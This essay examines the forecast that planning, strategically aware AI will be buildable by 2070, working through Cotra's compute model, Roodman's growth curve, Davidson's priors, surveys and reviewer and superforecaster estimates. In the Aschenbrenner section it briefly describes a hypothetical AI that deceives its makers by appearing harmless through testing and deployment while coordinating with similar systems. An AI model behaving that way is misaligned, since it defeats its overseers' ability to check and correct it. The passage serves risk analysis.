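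These weights are judgments, and most of the criticism Cotra received was about them. Some people thought the compute in the lifetime anchor would be enough, and others thought it would take as much as the evolution anchor. She told Filan that she had tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then counting only the three neural network anchors. The median hardly moved either time. The chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was much more sensitive to the weights, because it depends on the anchors that require the least compute. The weights therefore matter less for a forecast about 2070 than for one about 2030.

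### What developers could afford

The other half of the model concerns money and technology. A requirement that is hopeless in 2020 can come within reach because the methods improve, because chips get cheaper or because developers spend more. The research group Epoch AI summarized the rates that Cotra chose:

| Trend | Rate | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Requirement halves every 2 to 3 years | Differs by anchor |
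| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | Levels off after about six orders of magnitude |
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2 years after 2025 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |

She estimated algorithmic progress mostly from a study of image-recognition programs, whose efficiency had grown 44-fold since 2012. She based the spending ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

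Cotra expected spending to jump before 2025, when the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion and a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If spending then doubled every two years, a single run would cost around $400 billion, or 1 percent of American GDP, in the early 2040s. After that, spending could grow only as fast as the economy, about 3 percent a year. The limit on how far chip prices could fall matters much less for Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, because at the rate of decline she assumed, prices would not reach it until the late 2070s.

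*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that, by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the requirement and relatively little on these three trends. The imbalance mattered because, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she underestimated how fast the trends would grow.

### Finding the year

The two halves meet in one calculation. For each year, the model finds the chance that a developer can afford the requirement:

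**P(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × Pr[ Rᵢ ÷ Aᵢ(t) ≤ S(t) × D(t) ]**

P(t) is the probability that training a transformative model is affordable by year t. The sum runs over the six anchors, each with weight wᵢ. Rᵢ is the computation that anchor requires with 2020 methods, given as a probability distribution because it is uncertain. Aᵢ(t) is the factor by which algorithmic progress has reduced that requirement by year t. S(t) is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run and D(t) is the FLOP a dollar buys, so their product is the computation the developer can afford. The 10 percent for "none of these" adds nothing to the sum, because Cotra assumed that in that case nobody would develop transformative AI this century.

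To illustrate with round numbers how the model produces a date, suppose a transformative model needs 10³⁴ FLOP to train and the largest affordable run in 2020 is 10²³, a gap of 11 orders of magnitude. If better methods, cheaper chips and higher spending each double the effective size of the largest affordable run about every two and a half years, the gap shrinks by roughly 0.35 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing 11 by 0.35 gives about 31 years, so training becomes affordable in about 2051.

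At the same steady pace, the median requirement for short horizons comes within reach in about 2043, for long horizons in about 2063, and for evolution in 2071. The smallest and largest of these requirements differ by a factor of ten billion, but their dates are less than 30 years apart, so the forecast can be usable even though the requirement is very uncertain.

Cotra's actual trends are less even, with faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending reaches its ceiling. Her inputs imply a training run in 2050 of about $500 billion at 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, or 2 × 10³² FLOP. If methods are a thousand times more efficient by then, that is equivalent to 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is several times the medium-horizon median but hundreds of times less than the long-horizon median.

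The full calculation gives these probabilities that training is affordable:

| By | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | about 8% |
| 2050 | about 47% |
| 2070 | more than 65% |
| 2100 | about 78% |

The median is about 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Cotra (2022) wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that these results had been close to her overall view in 2020, but that she had since moved her own median to about 2040.

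The probability rises slowly after 2050. By then the lower-compute anchors have added most of the probability they can, spending is no longer growing rapidly, and the remaining anchors require enormous amounts of compute. The model caps the total probability at 90 percent.

The brain estimate influences these dates more than any other input. In the neural network anchors, it affects both the computation needed for each data point and the amount of data. A model that does ten times as much computation per second takes ten times as much computation to run on each data point, and it also has more parameters, so it needs more data. Cotra estimated that each extra order of magnitude in the model's computation adds about two orders of magnitude to its training compute. At the illustrative pace, that would delay the dates by more than five years. If the brain performed 10²⁰ FLOP per second, as Allyn-Feuer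 and Sanders supposed, the delay would be well over 20 years, and most of the probability before 2070 would disappear.

### A date for affordability

The model estimates when somebody could afford the training run for transformative AI, which Cotra used as a proxy for when such AI would arrive. Carlsmith's first premise is also about feasibility, so the model suits it well. The model's spending limit can even define "financially feasible" as costing no more than a large country might spend on a national project.

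AI could become transformative before the model's date if several specialized programs together did what Cotra expected of one large model. APS systems could come earlier still, since they need not speed up the economy. AI could also arrive later than the model's date, because a developer with enough computation may still lack suitable data or training environments. Cotra thought that such bottlenecks made her model overestimate the chance of transformative AI in the next few years. She thought it underestimated the chance in later decades, because researchers would probably have found ways to build AI that don't depend on scaling up the methods of 2020.

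Filan raised another possible delay. A computer that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would take more than 300 years to perform 10³⁰ of them, even if the owner could afford the electricity. Cotra replied that developers can process much of the data in parallel. With 100 million data points, they might process 100,000 at a time and need only 1,000 sequential steps. She was fairly comfortable with this for the anchors that require less computation, but unsure whether it would work for the evolution anchor or for very long horizons, where each data point takes years of experience.

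The compute model estimates the cost of training AI, not of running it, but its inputs imply a running cost. An AI system that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second uses 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in an hour. At the 2025 price, that hour costs $90. At Cotra's rate of decline, it would cost less than $25 by about 2030 and less than ten cents by 2050. On her assumptions, anyone who could afford to train a transformative model in 2050 could afford to run a very large number of copies. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders saw running cost as a far bigger obstacle, mainly because their estimate of the brain's computation was much higher.

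### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

The best-known criticism of the report came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for two decades. His 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argued that forecasters should not use biological anchors at all. He reasoned that evolution and human researchers look for intelligence in completely different ways, so the computation used by one is almost no guide to how much the other will need. As a parallel, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that artificial general intelligence would arrive as soon as engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer.

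Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and found two of Yudkowsky's arguments especially persuasive. One was this case against the anchors, and the other was that AI advances more through unpredictable paradigm shifts than through steady improvement in algorithms. Yudkowsky reasoned that if methods had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, researchers using the old methods with 50 times the computation should be able to match anything deep learning had achieved by 2021. He did not believe they could. Alexander thought Cotra had allowed for normal scientific progress but not for paradigm shifts.

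This second argument exposes a weakness in Cotra's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. She based it on how much less computation newer programs needed for a task that older ones could already do. That measure can't account for a new method that makes a previously impossible task possible.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions the report explicitly did not make. Cotra had not claimed that developers would build transformative AI by imitating evolution or training one giant model, and she had not treated her compute estimates as a complete forecast. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he acknowledged most of the specific weaknesses critics had named but still found the method useful because it limits the range of reasonable dates, even though it can't pinpoint one.

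The upper limit assumes a crude approach, in which researchers build AI by taking methods that already work and applying far more computation, up to the amount evolution used. If they find a cleverer approach, they will need less computation and finish sooner, so Epoch AI calls the result a "soft upper bound". The bound is soft because the crude approach could fail at any scale, a possibility Cotra covers with her last 10 percent, and because chip prices or spending might stop following her trends. The lower limit is weaker. It rests on the argument that somebody would already have transformative AI if it cost only a few million dollars.

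Cotra defended the model by arguing that the alternatives are worse. Many people forecast AI by comparing what it can do now with what it could do 20 years ago and extrapolating. She told Filan that nobody agrees on how to measure that progress. One person thinks AI has automated 0.1 percent of jobs and concludes that the rest will take a thousand years. Another thinks it has solved vision, hearing and language, and that putting the pieces together will take only a few more years. Computation, unlike this kind of progress, can be counted. After working through the anchors, she described her uncertainty as running from about 10 years to about 80, instead of from one to a thousand.

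That comparison doesn't answer Yudkowsky, since a quantity can be easy to count and still be irrelevant to the question. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that his point about method still stands. Anyone persuaded by his argument that the anchors carry no information should disregard the model's 2070 figure and look for other evidence on the first premise. His argument about paradigm shifts mostly challenges the median of 2052, because an efficiency breakthrough would bring the date forward and leave the premise true.

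## How did the evidence of 2021 become 65 percent?

Carlsmith showed no calculation for his 65 percent. He wrote that his views came partly from three investigations by colleagues at Open Philanthropy. One was Cotra's compute model, and the other two dealt with the history of the world economy and with how long ambitious research takes. Before giving his own estimate of "something like 65%", he also listed a few "quick data points": Cotra's figure for 2070, two forecasts from the website Metaculus, and a survey of machine learning researchers.

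Carlsmith described Cotra's figure as the probability that somebody develops transformative AI by 2070, but her model estimates only the probability that somebody can afford to train it by then.

### A growth curve that reaches infinity

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) asked what thousands of years of economic growth suggest about the future, without estimating what AI requires. He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In 1990 dollars, the series starts at $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each) and ends at $73.6 trillion.

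A quantity that grows exponentially has a fixed doubling time. World output has instead tended to double faster as it has grown. The latest doubling took about 19 years, and the earliest ones must have taken millennia. A curve of this form fits the series remarkably well:

**Y(t) = C ÷ (2047 − t)ᵏ**

Y is output in year t, and C and k are constants. As t approaches 2047, the number in parentheses shrinks toward zero and output rises toward infinity, which it reaches in 2047. The fitted curve gives $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, so cutting the time left before 2047 to a tenth multiplies output about sixtyfold.

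Roodman hoped to make this less absurd by adding random shocks to the model, to represent events like the Black Death. He ran this version forward 10,000 times from 2019. The median year of "explosion" was still 2047, with a 95 percent confidence range of 16 years either way, and explosion by the end of the century was almost inevitable. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* restates the result without infinities, as a 50 percent chance that output is growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2043. That is about as fast as Cotra expected the economy to grow with transformative AI, so the median date for her milestone is about nine years earlier in Roodman's model than in her own.

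The acceleration comes from investment in technology. Roodman illustrated it with an economy that has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. If people double the labor, capital and skills over a generation, output doubles, and if they also double the technology, it doubles again, to four. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one, raising each from two units to six. Tripling the labor, capital and skills triples output, and tripling the technology triples it again, to 36. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a steady rate however much people invest in it.

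Roodman did not take 2047 literally. His model fits poorly with both the industrial revolution, which was faster than earlier history would suggest, and recent decades, when growth has been slower and steadier than the curve. He noted that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960 and jokingly predicted that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked eight years after they published and has since halved. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated economy collapsed instead of exploding. He concluded that the human economy is unstable, and that if the old pattern continues, AI is the most plausible cause.

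The economic growth curve is thin support for a forecast about APS systems. It shows that an enormous acceleration would have precedents, so we can't dismiss transformative AI by claiming that economies always grow by a few percent a year, but it doesn't show that AI will cause an acceleration by 2070. AI could plausibly cause one by restoring an old feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. That loop has weakened as richer families have had fewer children. If machines could do the thinking, more output could again increase the number of minds producing ideas.

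### Sixty-four years without AGI

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College. Every year this person hears how many researchers work on AI, how much computing power they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by some later date, and defined AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money.

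One old answer comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen N days in a row. His rule gives a probability of (N + 1) ÷ (N + 2). After 64 straight years without AGI, it gives a 65 in 66 chance of another year without it, and so a 1 in 66 chance that AGI arrives that year. Over the years to 2036, the chance of AGI comes to about 20 percent.

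Davidson rejected this because of what the rule implies about 1956. Before any evidence comes in, it gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year and more than 90 percent in the first decade. He kept the structure of the rule but made the starting chance adjustable. In the version he favored:

**chance of AGI in the next year = 1 ÷ (g + n)**

Here n is the number of years so far without success, and 1/g is the chance of success in the first year. In Laplace's rule, g is 2.

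To choose g, Davidson looked for kinds of project that resemble AGI, including ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, and technology that transforms work and society. He thought these supported a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and his central choice was 1 in 300. After 64 years of failure, the next year's chance is 1 in 364, and the chance by 2036 is 4 percent. Extending the same formula to 2070 gives about 12 percent.

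Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, since AI research has grown so much. Davidson also counted increases in the total work done by researchers, which gave 8 percent by 2036, and increases in the computation used for the largest AI systems, which gave 15 percent. He weighted the three methods equally and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. Overall, he estimated 8 percent by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent) and 20 percent by 2100 (5 to 35 percent).

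In the forum discussion *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, one reader was still tempted by Laplace's rule. Davidson replied that even in a list of quick and dramatic technological advances, the average milestone had taken more than 50 years, and the list left out all the projects that failed. He also pointed out that starting out too optimistic can lead to a lower forecast later. Suppose someone in 1956 gave a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise trusted Laplace's rule. The rule makes 64 years of failure so unlikely that this person should now be 92 percent sure AGI is impossible and give it only a 1.6 percent chance of arriving by 2036. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, the failures would be much less surprising, and the chance by 2036 would be 6.3 percent. Davidson conceded that knowing about the failures might have influenced his choice of first-year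 chance, in which case his range was too low.

### Where the three investigations disagree

Cotra's compute model gives more than 65 percent by 2070. Davidson's central estimates are 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, so his central estimate for 2070 must lie between them. Even his highest estimate for 2100 is only about half of Cotra's for 2070. Roodman's curve, taken at face value, has most likely exploded by 2070.

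Some of the gap between Cotra and Davidson comes from their definitions, since transformative AI, unlike AGI, need not be able to do virtually every cognitive task. Most of it comes from their evidence, because Cotra's model consists almost entirely of evidence that Davidson deliberately excluded. He left out everything AI research had achieved, all comparisons with the brain, every estimate of the computation AGI might need and the opinions of AI researchers. He meant his figure as a starting point for readers to adjust in light of that evidence.

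If the starting point for 2070 is 15 percent, the odds are about 1 to 6. At 65 percent they are almost 2 to 1. Someone who moves from 15 to 65 percent is therefore treating everything known about AI as strong enough evidence to multiply the odds by about ten. A reader who finds the biological anchors persuasive may think that reasonable, but one who rejects them needs to justify the factor with other evidence, such as the rapid progress of deep learning, or should end up well below 65 percent.

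Davidson's study weakens one popular argument for a very low forecast, which is that researchers are unlikely to build AGI soon because they have failed for so long. In his framework, the long failure mainly rules out high confidence that AGI is imminent. Anyone who put the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5 percent must have believed before AI research started that building AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

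### What forecasters and researchers said

Metaculus is a public website that collects and combines its users' probabilities. In mid-April 2021, its forecasters gave a median probability of 54 percent to "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, and their median date for the first AGI was 2038, though both terms had special meanings.

Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* asks for a single system that can pass four tests, each within reach of a typical college-educated person:

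- hold a conversation well enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a human;
- score at least 90 percent on Winograd problems, which involve working out what a pronoun refers to;
- score as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the math section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

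Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* quotes the rules of the parity test. Three expert interviewers spend two hours putting the same questions to the machine and to three graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science from leading universities. The interviewers pick questions that favor the humans, and a neutral third party grades the answers without knowing who gave them.

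Neither test has much to do with power. A machine could pass the AGI question's four tests without beating the best humans at anything, and an AI that hacked better than any human might still be unable to get past the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. The forecasts were also for dates 30 years before Carlsmith's deadline. Two months before his report, Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) gave the AGI median as 2036, with the middle half of the probability between 2029 and 2059. The forecasters therefore gave AGI about a 75 percent chance of arriving by 2059. If Carlsmith had relied on Metaculus for general AI, his figure for 2070 would have been higher than 65 percent.

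The survey pointed both ways. Katja Grace wrote to leading AI researchers in 2016, and 352 of them answered, as Alexander recounts in *Through a Glass Darkly*. Grace and colleagues published the results in 2017. Carlsmith reported these median probabilities for 2066:

| What the researchers forecast | Probability by 2066 |
|---|---|
| Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | more than 30% or more than 50% |
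| Full automation of labor | 3% or 10% |

Each row has two answers because Grace's team asked the question in two ways. Some researchers estimated the probability that machines would reach the milestone within a given number of years. Others estimated how many years it would take for that probability to reach a given level, and they tended to expect the milestone sooner.

The difference between the rows is much stranger. Full automation meant that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not employers had adopted them. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore be at least as likely as the first milestone, but the researchers gave it a probability several times lower.

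Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. The automation question also came after several about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Someone who has just pictured an operating room may think of the awkward parts of real work, while the abstract phrase "every task" makes those difficulties easy to overlook. Some people may also have been thinking of how long hospitals would take to replace surgeons, even though they were told to consider only what was feasible. We can't tell from the answers which group was closer to the truth.

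The average forecasts were fairly stable from one survey to the next, but forecasts from the same people were less stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey in which newly contacted researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. Researchers who had also taken part in 2016 moved their date from 2062 to 2076.

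Carlsmith called the 2016 answers "notably inconsistent" and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight. Both milestones are also harder to reach than his own, so their probabilities set at most a minimum for the first premise. An expert could, without contradiction, give 10 percent to full automation and 65 percent to APS systems.

### A trillion times more computation

Carlsmith came closest to breaking down his thinking after he had published the number, in a debate with one of his reviewers. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagined a fairy who makes all computers twelve orders of magnitude faster in 2016. Five years later, developers would be training systems with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³. Kokotajlo asked whether one of those systems would be enough to transform the world.

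Kokotajlo described five ways people might use 10³⁵ FLOP of computation. They could train a vastly larger version of GPT-3, or train a network the size of a human brain, which he called OmegaStar, to play tens of thousands of computer games. They could also rerun evolution in simulation, imitate brain scans, or design new technology by brute-force search. He thought it at least 80 percent likely that this much computation would be enough using only the ideas of 2020.

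Kokotajlo then argued that anyone who gives 80 percent to the first twelve orders of magnitude should give at least 40 percent to the first six, which end at 10²⁹ FLOP. Giving much less would mean concentrating probability just below 10³⁵ FLOP, with a steep drop after that. This would require great confidence about the difference between two outlandish scenarios that nobody has ever seen. He also expected developers to gain about six orders of magnitude by 2030 through bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms. If all three steps hold, there is a good chance of APS systems by 2030.

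Carlsmith suspected that the first step was persuasive partly because a trillion sounds impressive, and he wanted to see how the method would have done in earlier decades. In *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Kokotajlo answered that before about 2010 nobody had scaling trends to extrapolate and the computation used for AI was growing by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade, so nobody then could have used the argument to predict AI within a few years. He added that the 2020s were the decade when models would approach the size of the human brain.

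Carlsmith tried the exercise anyway, warning that he was making up the numbers as he went. He considered the routes in order, giving each a probability that assumes the earlier ones fail:

| Route to APS systems with 10³⁵ FLOP and 2020 techniques | Chance if earlier routes fail | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up and fine-tune models like GPT-3 | 35% | 35 points |
| Train something like OmegaStar, perhaps with simulated evolution | 40% | 26 points |
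| Anything else | 10% | 4 points |

These come to 65 percent. An earlier version of his reply gave 25 percent for the first route and 55 percent overall, which suggests he did not hold the figures firmly.

Carlsmith estimated a 25 percent chance that 10²⁹ FLOP or less would be enough. He subtracted five points because the world would also need time to collect data, run experiments and raise money. That left about 20 percent for APS systems by 2030, plus something extra for unexpected new techniques. The figure assumed that the computation would be available, but he was not sure anybody would spend $50 billion on one training run by then. He said 20 percent felt high compared with his usual thinking, but not wildly so.

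The debate narrowed the disagreement. Both men expected the scaling trends behind the GPT models to continue for at least a few more orders of magnitude. Carlsmith accepted something close to Kokotajlo's second step for people who start at 80 percent, and Kokotajlo accepted that someone who starts lower can reasonably assign much less than 40 percent to the first six orders of magnitude. They still disagreed about what the trends would lead to. Kokotajlo expected new abilities to keep appearing as models grew, while Carlsmith thought models might improve on benchmarks and become excellent text predictors and test takers without being APS systems.

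They also disagreed about whether the remaining gap mattered. Kokotajlo, whose forecast for 2030 was 50 percent, thought 20 percent was close enough that they had little left to argue about. Carlsmith thought the difference could well affect decisions, especially if the danger is greater when APS systems arrive early.

### The step to 65 percent

The 65 percent in that exchange is the chance that a certain amount of computation would be enough, while the 65 percent forecast is the chance that people can build APS systems by 2070. Getting from the first to the second requires a forecast of when that computation becomes affordable.

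Under Cotra's assumptions, the largest affordable training run reaches the equivalent of 10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods by about 2050. Together with Carlsmith's breakdown, that implies a probability of roughly 65 percent by 2050, before any deduction for engineering delays, and a higher one by 2070. Carlsmith also wrote that the exercise might raise his overall forecast. He counted this in favor of Kokotajlo's argument but worried that the exercise was distorting his judgment.

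Carlsmith's original estimate is puzzling in the same way. APS systems are an easier milestone than transformative AI, so they should have a higher probability, yet he gave them about the same probability as transformative AI has in Cotra's model.

Carlsmith may have raised his estimate because the milestone was easier, then lowered it again because of the less optimistic evidence. He cited Davidson's study and the survey's low answers on full automation, both of which would lead a cautious person to go below the compute model's result. He never described such a discount, but it would be sensible because the model depends so heavily on one contested method.

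The definition of an APS system could also account for some of the difference. Carlsmith required planning and strategic awareness, and Cotra didn't. If a large collection of specialized programs could transform the economy without planning anything, transformative AI might be feasible before APS systems are. This can't explain much, however, because the first premise concerns only whether people could build planning systems if they wanted to, and a civilization able to automate most of its economy probably could.

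The forecast is also rounded. All six of Carlsmith's probabilities are multiples of five, and "something like 65%" could easily mean anything from 60 to 70 percent, so readers couldn't detect an adjustment of a few points in either direction.

Carlsmith's colleagues probably influenced his forecast as well, though they would have pushed it up. All three investigations came from a single foundation team that had taken up "AI soon" as a hypothesis to examine. People who choose to work on such a team are more likely than most to find the hypothesis plausible. The studies also overlap. Cotra's model started from Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, so part of the evidence for his 65 percent was his own earlier judgment, and Davidson thanked both of them for comments. A reader therefore shouldn't treat the three reports as independent evidence. Their results differed widely, though,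 which suggests that the team was not just repeating a shared view.

Carlsmith was more certain about the lower limit of a reasonable forecast than about his own figure. He could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but wrote that anything less than about 10 percent seemed to him "weirdly confident". He reasoned that someone at 5 percent is 95 percent sure that nobody will be able to build APS systems by 2070. People often treat the difficulty of forecasting AI as a reason to give dramatic events a tiny probability, but in his view it is also a reason to doubt that anyone can be so sure.

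Davidson's study makes 10 percent look less weird than Carlsmith suggests. Someone who ignored everything that had happened inside AI research could start from 12 percent for AGI by 2070, or lower with a more pessimistic choice of g. They would have to raise that estimate because the definition of an APS system is easier to meet, and raise it again for deep learning's successes, unless they had strong reasons to think current methods would stall. Carlsmith's floor is fair for anyone who accepts that the progress of the 2010s was at least some evidence that APS systems were getting closer.

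## Did reviewers and superforecasters agree?

Open Philanthropy asked two groups for their own probability that the first premise is true, and both medians were close to Carlsmith's 65 percent. The median was 70 percent among twelve reviewers of his draft and 67.5 percent among twenty-one superforecasters working alone. A somewhat larger group of superforecasters later reached 80 percent.

The individual answers were much further apart, ranging from 5 percent to more than 99 percent. Two superforecasters went below 10 percent, the level below which Carlsmith considered a forecast overconfident. Some of this spread comes from disagreement about how fast AI will progress, and some comes from different readings of the definition of an APS system.

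### The twelve reviewers

*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the twelve published forecasts of the first premise and each reviewer's main objections to the argument.

| Reviewer | Probability | Comment on timelines or the definition |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | Building APS systems may depend on understanding AI goals |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | Strategic planning is very hard |
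| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | "Planning" and "objectives" are unclear |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | – |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | "Strategic awareness" is unclear |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | The draft should say more about timelines |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | – |
| David Thorstad | 75% | "Planning" and "strategic awareness" are unclear |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | Median year is 2030 |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Expects APS systems sooner than Carlsmith does |
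| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | – |
| Anonymous computer scientist | above 99% | Hesitant about the definition |

Carlsmith explained in a comment how the reviewers were chosen. Open Philanthropy approached a few because it expected them to have well-developed views and to disagree with the draft in one direction or the other, and others to see how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. It also invited reviews from the Global Priorities Institute, a research center at Oxford. When a commenter remarked on the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers, Carlsmith replied that their reactions had not been the priority. An academic economist who works on AI wrote a thirteenth review but declined to publish it.

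The reviewers' median of 70 percent is a poor guide to expert opinion. If a foundation recruits critics from both sides, the median depends on how many it recruits from each. The reviewers had also read Carlsmith's 65 percent before they answered, and two gave the same number.

The highest forecast, from the computer scientist, could mean "more than 0.99 percent" instead of "more than 99 percent". It would then be the lowest forecast, and the median would fall to 65 percent.

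A reviewer could give this premise a high probability without being worried about AI. Thorstad, one of the argument's harshest critics, gave it 75 percent, ten points more than Carlsmith did.

### The low forecasts

Aschenbrenner gave 25 percent in August 2021 because he thought strategic awareness was most of the difficulty. He wrote on the Open Philanthropy form that this kind of long-range planning seemed much harder to achieve than a language model as capable as a human. He therefore considered APS systems substantially less likely than very powerful AI in general, and expected a period in which AI was extremely capable but not yet strategic. He added that he was no expert and would have liked to read more about what that period would look like.

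Aschenbrenner was thinking of a very demanding kind of planning, in which a system deceives its makers by seeming harmless through extensive testing and then extensive real-world use, while coordinating with similar systems doing the same. Carlsmith agreed that the planning would probably have to be sophisticated and that a human-level language model would not automatically be capable of it. But he said he was explicitly forecasting something more advanced than such a model, and he did not think the systems would have to coordinate.

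Aschenbrenner set a stricter standard than the definition of an APS system does. An APS system could understand power as well as a person does and still be caught the first time it tried to deceive anyone. The later premises cover whether APS systems could keep up a deception for years, so some of Aschenbrenner's doubt arguably belongs there. Moving it would raise his forecast for the first premise.

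Garfinkel gave 30 percent. He wrote at length about the definition on his Open Philanthropy form but put no explanation next to the number. It may reflect his reading of the premise, which he took to mean that people could "fully automate some large and important domains of human activity", for example by designing and producing new technology without any human labor. An AI system that was only a superb hacker would fall well short of that.

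Garfinkel also had a narrower idea of planning than Carlsmith. In the comments on the reviews, he illustrated it with two versions of AlphaGo. The standard version simulates many sequences of moves before it chooses one, so it can choose better with more time. A stripped-down version passes the position through a neural network once and plays the move that comes out, so extra time makes no difference. He thought only the standard version was planning, because a planner should be able to improve its decisions without further learning.

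Kokotajlo suggested that a large enough network, trained for long enough, would end up doing something like those simulations internally. Garfinkel doubted it, because planning takes many steps in a row and he thought a network would need a huge number of layers (the successive stages of its calculation) to fit them in.

Carlsmith agreed that a system is more dangerous if planning also improves its policy, since it can then change its behavior without new data. But he still thought planning individual decisions was enough for a system to notice that power would help it.

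This dispute probably explains little of Garfinkel's 30 percent estimate. He said that whether simple networks can plan might not matter much in practice, because other kinds of network would be more important. He also thought that building very capable systems without planning would often be dramatically less efficient. Someone with those views should expect the most powerful AI to plan, so most of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's must come from doubt that such powerful AI will be feasible by 2070.

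Wallace, a philosopher of physics, was the most skeptical of the twelve, at 10 percent. He suspected that learning how to build APS systems is closely connected with understanding the goals and motivations of AI, and he doubted that anyone would teach an AI system its goals with something as crude as training data. If he is right, developers can't build APS systems just by adding computation to the methods of 2021, so a forecast like Cotra's is little help in predicting when they will become feasible. The premise would then depend on a scientific advance whose timing nobody knows how to predict.

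### The high forecasts

Kokotajlo gave APS systems a 50 percent chance by 2030 but only a 77 percent chance by 2070, so the forty years after 2030 add just 27 points. This fits his argument about twelve orders of magnitude, which relies on a rapid increase in computation during the 2020s. If developers make that increase and still have no APS systems, the argument has failed and he has less reason to be confident of them by 2070.

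If APS systems are not feasible by 2030, Kokotajlo's numbers imply a 54 percent chance that they become feasible by 2070. In their debate, Carlsmith roughly estimated a 20 percent chance by 2030, which together with his 65 percent for 2070 implies a 56 percent chance under the same condition. On these figures, they disagreed strongly about the 2020s but hardly at all about the following four decades.

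Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave the premise 85 percent, or odds of almost 6 to 1, about three times Carlsmith's. Most of his criticism was about what would happen once APS systems existed, because he expected civilization to respond incompetently even to clear warnings.

### Superforecasters working alone

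The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, proposed the superforecaster study in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the study when FTX collapsed, and its records list a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment. The superforecasters filled out nearly the same form as the earlier reviewers.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes two ways people become superforecasters. Some finished in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a given year of a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence. Others did very well on Good Judgment's public forecasting site, and the company then invited them to join.

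In September 2022, 21 superforecasters gave their probabilities without consulting each other.

| Probability for the first premise | Superforecasters |
|---|---|
| 5 to 20% | 5 |
| 35% | 2 |
| 60 to 70% | 5 |
| 80 to 91.5% | 9 |

Seven people thought the premise fairly unlikely, nine thought it very likely, and nobody chose a number between 35 and 60 percent. The median of 67.5 percent is one person's answer and doesn't show this split.

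Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 superforecasters as AI experts. Their median forecast was 75 percent, compared with 60 percent for the other eleven. Forecasts varied widely within both groups, each of which included one person below 10 percent and several at 90 percent or above.

One expert gave two forecasts, for two different definitions of strategic awareness. Carlsmith averaged them to get 91.5 percent, as he explained in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Since neither forecast could exceed 100 percent, both must have been at least 83 percent, so this expert was confident under either definition. A superforecaster with more doubts might have given two very different answers.

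### From 67.5 to 80 percent

Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the superforecasters, joined by others, could work as a team and challenge each other. It reopened the questions for final updates in May 2023. The median of everyone's latest forecast was 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, about double the odds implied by a 65 percent forecast.

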